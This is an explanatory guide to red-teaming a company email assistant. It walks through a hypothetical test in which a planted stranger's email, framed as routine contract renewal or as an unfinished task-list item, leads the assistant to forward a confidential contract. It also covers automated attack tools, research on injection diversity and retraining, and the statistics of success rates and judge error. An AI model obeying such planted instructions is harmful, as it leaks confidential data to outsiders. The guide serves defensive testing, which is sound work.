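The testers spend day 1 mapping the system. They give the email assistant a dozen ordinary tasks, read the logs and mark on the system diagram where outside text comes in, which tools it can affect and whose login each tool uses. They notice that when someone asks about a supplier, the assistant retrieves the supplier's confidential contract along with any email that mentions the supplier, including mail from strangers. They also notice that the sending tool checks only whether an address has the right format. One of them calls the tool directly ten times with a stranger's address, and it accepts the message every time.

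Goal 2, reading another employee's mail, looks much less promising. The mail-reading tool uses the login of the employee making the request, and all 40 direct calls that try to open a different test mailbox fail. The testers have also read the code that rejects these calls, so they don't need hundreds more tries.

From day 2 to day 4, they probe by hand. For goal 1, one tester plants an email from a stranger in the test mailbox, then asks the assistant an innocent question about the contract. A blunt instruction to forward the contract fails in all 30 tries. An email that presents the forwarding as a routine part of renewing the contract works on the seventeenth try. She then changes one detail at a time and learns that the email has to name the supplier, because otherwise the search doesn't retrieve it with the contract. This takes most of two days, but it shows her that retrieval is part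 of the fault.

Her colleague works on goal 4, playing an employee in distress. When he opens by saying he is in despair, the assistant answers with care and suggests people he could talk to. When he mentions his despair in passing while asking for a handover note, the assistant sometimes writes the note and ignores the despair. Under the standard the psychologist wrote before the test, that is a harmful reply.

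For every attempt, testers save the exact input, the retrieved passages, the tool calls, the reply, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Japan AISI makes record keeping a separate step in its guide. Keeping these records is tedious, but without them a developer may be unable to reproduce a fault that appears once in 50 runs.

### What the tools automate

On days 5 and 6 a program takes over the repetition. It has a language model rewrite the renewal email in 40 ways and tries each version ten times. It also plays the distressed employee in 1,000 conversations. The testers could write this program themselves or use an existing tool. Three open-source tools cover different parts of the work:

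| Tool | What it automates | What the testers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Rewriting prompts, holding attack conversations over several turns and scoring the replies | Choose suitable attacks, connect the assistant and define success |
| garak, from the chip company NVIDIA | Running a large collection of ready-made probes for problems such as prompt injection, bias and invented facts | Decide which probes matter for this product and check the reported hits |
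| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Running set tasks on a model or agent, recording each step and applying a scoring rule | Write the tasks, the planted data and the scoring rule |

For the first goal, the testers could use Inspect to restore the sandbox before each run and search the mail log afterwards. PyRIT suits the distressed-employee conversations better because they require a program that reacts to each reply.

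Testers can't learn from any of the tools what the company's mail server would allow. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* warns that any agent memory, roles or permissions in a PyRIT test are simulated. If a model in such a test refuses to open the finance director's mailbox, the testers learn something about the model, but they still don't know whether the real access controls would block the attempt.

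Setting up these tools also takes skill. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (May 2026) complain that testers spend weeks connecting attacks, disguises and scoring programs, and claim that their own system cuts this to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, the company whose platform the paper presents. On the platform, a tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, writes the test program, runs it and sorts the results.

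Their evidence is one case study, in which the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout model on 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. It made 674 attacks, with 7,727 tries in all, in about three hours. The researchers compare this with "weeks" of work by hand, but they didn't measure that time, since no expert team did the same job. They say a full engagement would take days, and acknowledge that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

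The reported success rate of 85% also appears to include failed attacks. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak and another 20 produced a partial one. The 85% matches the platform's 573 "findings" divided by 674, and the counts suggest that 152 of these findings were replies that the platform had also classed as refusals. Another reason for caution is that the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

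Other evidence also suggests that automation helps. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by two of them, of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people who can automate an attack may also be better attackers.

The claim about hours is plausible for the stage where a program tries variations. For the email assistant, that stage takes two of the ten days. A faster program wouldn't shorten the mapping, the psychologist's reading or the repairs.

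### When more successes teach less

Nine of the program's 400 attempts with the renewal email succeed. The testers sort the nine by technique and find that eight are rewordings of the same trick, while the ninth makes the forwarding look like an unfinished item on the assistant's own task list. They therefore report two techniques instead of nine attacks.

The difference matters when developers retrain an agent on successful injections so that it learns to ignore them. One might expect a larger collection of injections to produce a more resistant agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model that learns by trial and error, earning a reward whenever its injection hijacks the target agent.

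The researchers ran both attackers against two small models on 560 tasks, kept every injection that worked and retrained each model on each collection. They used two retraining methods. In "copying", the model learned to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no attack. In "practice", it attempted the tasks under attack and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo and recorded the highest success rate of the three.

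| Model and retraining | Injections from PISmith | Injections from RL-Hammer | Tasks hijacked after PISmith training | Tasks hijacked after RL-Hammer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, practice | 7,132 | 4,282 | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 7,132 | 4,282 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, practice | 1,783 | 1,671 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 1,783 | 1,671 | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

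The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks, and the Llama collections were nearly the same size. The result therefore depends mostly on the first row. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore come from tasks with known weaknesses and would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

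He and colleagues think the attackers had become stuck on a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of technique instead, He and colleagues used language models in three steps:

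1. One model described how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program reduced thousands of these descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques.
3. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a set of attacks that the attackers had never seen.

RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own attacker, which earns an extra reward for a new technique, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These results fit the researchers' explanation that the other attackers lacked variety, though they call this only a likely cause, and language models did both the describing and the grading. *AutoPI* (2026) also argues that a red-teaming method should find substantially different attacks, because developers reuse the successful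 ones for training and testing.

A model with a low hijacking rate may also have become worse at its ordinary tasks. After retraining by copying, Llama-8B completed only about 16% of its ordinary tasks, down from 40%. When He and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with their own full method, it completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks on the models tested this way.

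### Success rates and repeated tries

The best version of the renewal email succeeded twice in ten tries, which suggests a 20% success rate. On day 7 the tester runs the same email 200 more times, each in a fresh copy of the sandbox, and the contract leaks in four of those runs, or 2%.

The first rate was probably luck. Even if all 40 versions had a true success rate of 2%, there would be a 48% chance that at least one would succeed two or more times in ten tries. A team that tries many versions and reports the best one's score will therefore usually overstate that version's true success rate. It should choose an attack in one set of runs and measure its success rate in another.

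Four successes in 200 runs give an estimated success rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%. This interval is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result.

An attacker can try again, so a 2% success rate per try can add up to a high chance of at least one success. If each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 50, that is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Using the ends of the confidence interval for p gives about 22% and 92%. The attacker doesn't need to send 50 emails, because one email stays in the mailbox and can succeed each time the employee asks about the contract.

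The same arithmetic applies when nothing goes wrong. For goal 3, the testers make 100 vague requests about a full calendar, and the assistant never makes an unauthorised change. If it actually made such changes 3% of the time, it would still pass all 100 tests about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the testers can only rule out rates above about 3%. If each of the 400 employees made one such request a week, a 3% rate would mean about 12 unauthorised changes a week. In general, after n clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the same confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 clean runs.

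### Are repeated tries independent?

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025 when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, gives a way to check this. CAISI staff attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. A single try succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 tries of each attack, the average rose to 80%.

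If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached 92% after three tries, and the chance that all 25 tries failed would have been less than one in a billion. CAISI found a rate of only 80% after 25 tries, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others. For example, if four fifths of the attacks had a 71% chance on each try and the rest had no chance, the average would be 57% after one try and 80% after 25. The real pattern was probably less tidy, and CAISI reports large differences between the five tasks.

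When cases differ like this, using the average rate in the formula overstates the attacker's chance of succeeding in a particular case. The tester's 200 runs all used one mailbox and one question, so her 64% is a reasonable estimate for that situation. It doesn't show what would happen in the other 399 mailboxes, some of which may contain no contract.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because it assumes the attacker repeats the same attack, while a real one may change the email after each failure. CAISI developed new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute and tried them on tasks held back for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

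*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows that comparing attacks can be badly misleading when they get different numbers of tries. In one published experiment, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG, the method that computes attack strings, scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while GCG got only one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

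The researchers also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model. A newcomer who wants to know whether a clever attack works should first measure how often the plain request works with the same number of tries.

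### When the judge is wrong

For goal 1, the testers can search the mail log for the contract's invented sentence, and they rarely disagree about the result. Goal 4 is harder because someone has to read each conversation. The psychologist can't read 1,000 in two days, so a language model reads them first and flags the ones that seem harmful.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 conversations contain a harmful reply. The judge detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 harmful conversations and about 29 of the 980 harmless ones. Of the 47 flagged conversations the psychologist reads, only 18, or about 38%, are harmful. Most of the flags are false alarms, even at a 3% false-alarm rate, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

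Using the judge's count, the testers would report a rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%. They would also miss two harmful conversations that the judge did not flag. Reading 100 unflagged conversations at random would give them only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two. The testers therefore report that the psychologist confirmed 18 cases and that there may be more.

The attack success rate a judge reports is its detection rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of attacks that failed. The judge's detection and false-alarm rates can both differ between systems, so using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which half the attacks on each of two models succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge detects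 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%, so the second model looks much worse although the two are equally safe.

Repeated tries make false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, it would record at least one successful attack in 50 tries about 78% of the time, even against a model that never gave a harmful reply.

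*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used automated judges with 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The reported success rate was especially inflated for an attack that tries up to 10,000 slight variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that scores as most harmful, because each try gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

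The coin-flip result covers only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so few of them were the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The result is still relevant to a red team, since the flagged replies are the ones it would report. The human labels measured whether the model tried to comply, so a reply with useless instructions could count as harmful. Even perfect agreement with the labels wouldn't prove that the content was dangerous.

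The company can check its own judge before relying on it. The psychologist labels 100 varied replies, and the testers compare her labels with the judge's. They also use one judge to guide an automated attack and a separate one to confirm the results, because an attack program rewarded by a judge may learn to fool it.

### A complete finding record

On day 8 the testers write the report. The first page is for the head of IT, who has to decide about the launch. There the testers report that goals 1 and 4 succeeded, and that goals 2 and 3 did not succeed in the numbers of tries given. For each finding, they then write a record that a developer can act on.

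The contract leak requires two weaknesses, one in retrieval and one in the sending tool. The testers therefore keep both in one record, with a separate repair and owner for each.

| Entry | Finding 1: a stranger can obtain a contract | Finding 2: the assistant ignores distress |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Pipeline and plugin | Prompt |
| Conditions | Current version with normal settings. The attacker knows the supplier's name, and the employee asks about the contract | Current version with normal settings. The employee mentions despair while asking for something else |
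| Steps | 1. A stranger's email names the supplier and presents forwarding the contract as routine. 2. An employee asks about the contract. 3. Retrieval puts the email and the contract in the same context window. 4. The model calls the sending tool. 5. The tool accepts the stranger's address | 1. An employee asks for a handover note and says in passing that he can't go on. 2. The assistant writes the note and doesn't respond to the rest |
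| Rate | 4 of 200 fresh runs, or 2% (95% interval 0.5% to 5%). The tool accepted all 10 direct calls | At least 18 of 1,000 simulated conversations |
| Evidence | Mail logs containing the contract's invented sentence, and a saved copy of the sandbox | Conversations that the psychologist confirmed, with her reasons |
| Impact | A confidential contract leaves the company, and nobody can recall it. The estimated cost is $300,000 | Someone at risk gets no help and may feel dismissed |
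| Severity | Critical | High |
| Repair | Keep strangers' mail out of the context window when it contains a confidential file. Make the sending tool reject unknown addresses | Tell the assistant in its system prompt to respond to distress before doing the task, and to give the company's support contacts |
| Owner | The head of search for retrieval, and the mail developer for the tool | The product manager, with the psychologist's approval of the wording |
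| Retest | Day 10 | Day 10 |

The company and the testers agreed on the severity levels before the tests, so nobody could lower a finding's rating to save the launch date. "Critical" means that an outsider can cause serious harm that nobody can undo. "High" means serious harm to a person, or serious harm to the company that only an insider or an accident can cause. "Medium" means harm that is reversible but expensive, and "low" means a nuisance.

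The success rate has little influence on these levels because attackers can repeat their attempts. CAISI similarly points out that, among its five tasks, large-scale theft of a user's files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email, so developers still need to prevent it. Running a malicious script had both a high success rate and severe consequences.

Automated severity ratings can misjudge how serious a finding is in context. The platform that Dheekonda and colleagues describe combines the type of harm with a score for how fully the model complied. Its rules rate a complete leak of a system prompt as critical, even if the company has published that prompt. In the Llama Scout test, the platform rated a job advertisement with gendered wording as high severity. The platform lets people change a rating and record their reasons, and a company should have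 someone review the rating of every finding that might delay a launch.

### Repair and retest

The developers make both repairs for finding 1 on day 9. On day 10 the tester repeats the direct calls, and the sending tool now rejects all ten. She also runs the renewal email another 200 times. Retrieval excludes the email every time, and no contract is sent out.

She still doesn't know whether the sending tool would stop a real attempt by the model, because the email never reached the model. So she switches off the retrieval repair and runs the test again. The model tries to send the contract in five of 200 runs and the tool blocks all five, so each repair works without the other.

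Both repairs use the company's list of known customers and suppliers to decide who counts as a stranger, so she changes the attack and sends the email from a listed supplier's test account. She gets another supplier's contract in three of 200 runs.

The testers have achieved goal 1 again, so under the agreed scope the head of IT delays the launch. The developers spend another week making the tool hold any message with a confidential attachment until a person approves the recipient and the file. The testers return for half a day and confirm that no such message leaves without approval. OWASP's testing steps include estimating the remaining risk. Here, the remaining risk is that an employee approves a harmful message without reading it. The head of IT accepts this risk in writing for a small pilot.

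For finding 2, the program holds 1,000 new conversations with the revised system prompt. The judge flags 33, down from 47, and the psychologist confirms three of those, down from 18. The drop in flags understates the improvement because the other 30 are false alarms, which the repair was never going to reduce. The testers also send 200 harmless requests containing phrases such as "this deadline is killing me", to check that the assistant doesn't answer every complaint about work with a helpline number.

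### Regression tests

The company turns each confirmed attack into a monitoring rule and a regression test, which checks whether an old fault has come back. This matches the last phase of the OWASP manual that NeuralTrust describes. For finding 1, the rule could raise an alert whenever the assistant tries to send a confidential file to a new address.

The direct call to the sending tool makes a simple regression test. It takes a second, and the tool should reject the address every time. Tests that depend on the model need many runs. If a fault returns at its old rate of 2%, a test of 20 runs will miss it about 67% of the time. The company needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

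What the company repeats depends on what has changed, and since a fixed list can't reveal new attacks, some changes also call for fresh probing:

- After a new model version, the company runs all the tests that depend on the model and spends half a day on fresh manual probing.
- After a change to the system prompt, it repeats the conversations with the distressed employee and the renewal email.
- When it adds a plugin or changes a permission, it calls the tool directly with forbidden requests, then tests it together with the existing tools.
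- When it changes the search index or the document store, it checks access with two different accounts and plants the stranger's email again.
- After a real incident, or when someone publishes an attack that could work on the assistant, it tries that attack on a test copy within days.

The company also schedules another round of testing, perhaps in six months, in case the provider has changed the model without telling anyone.
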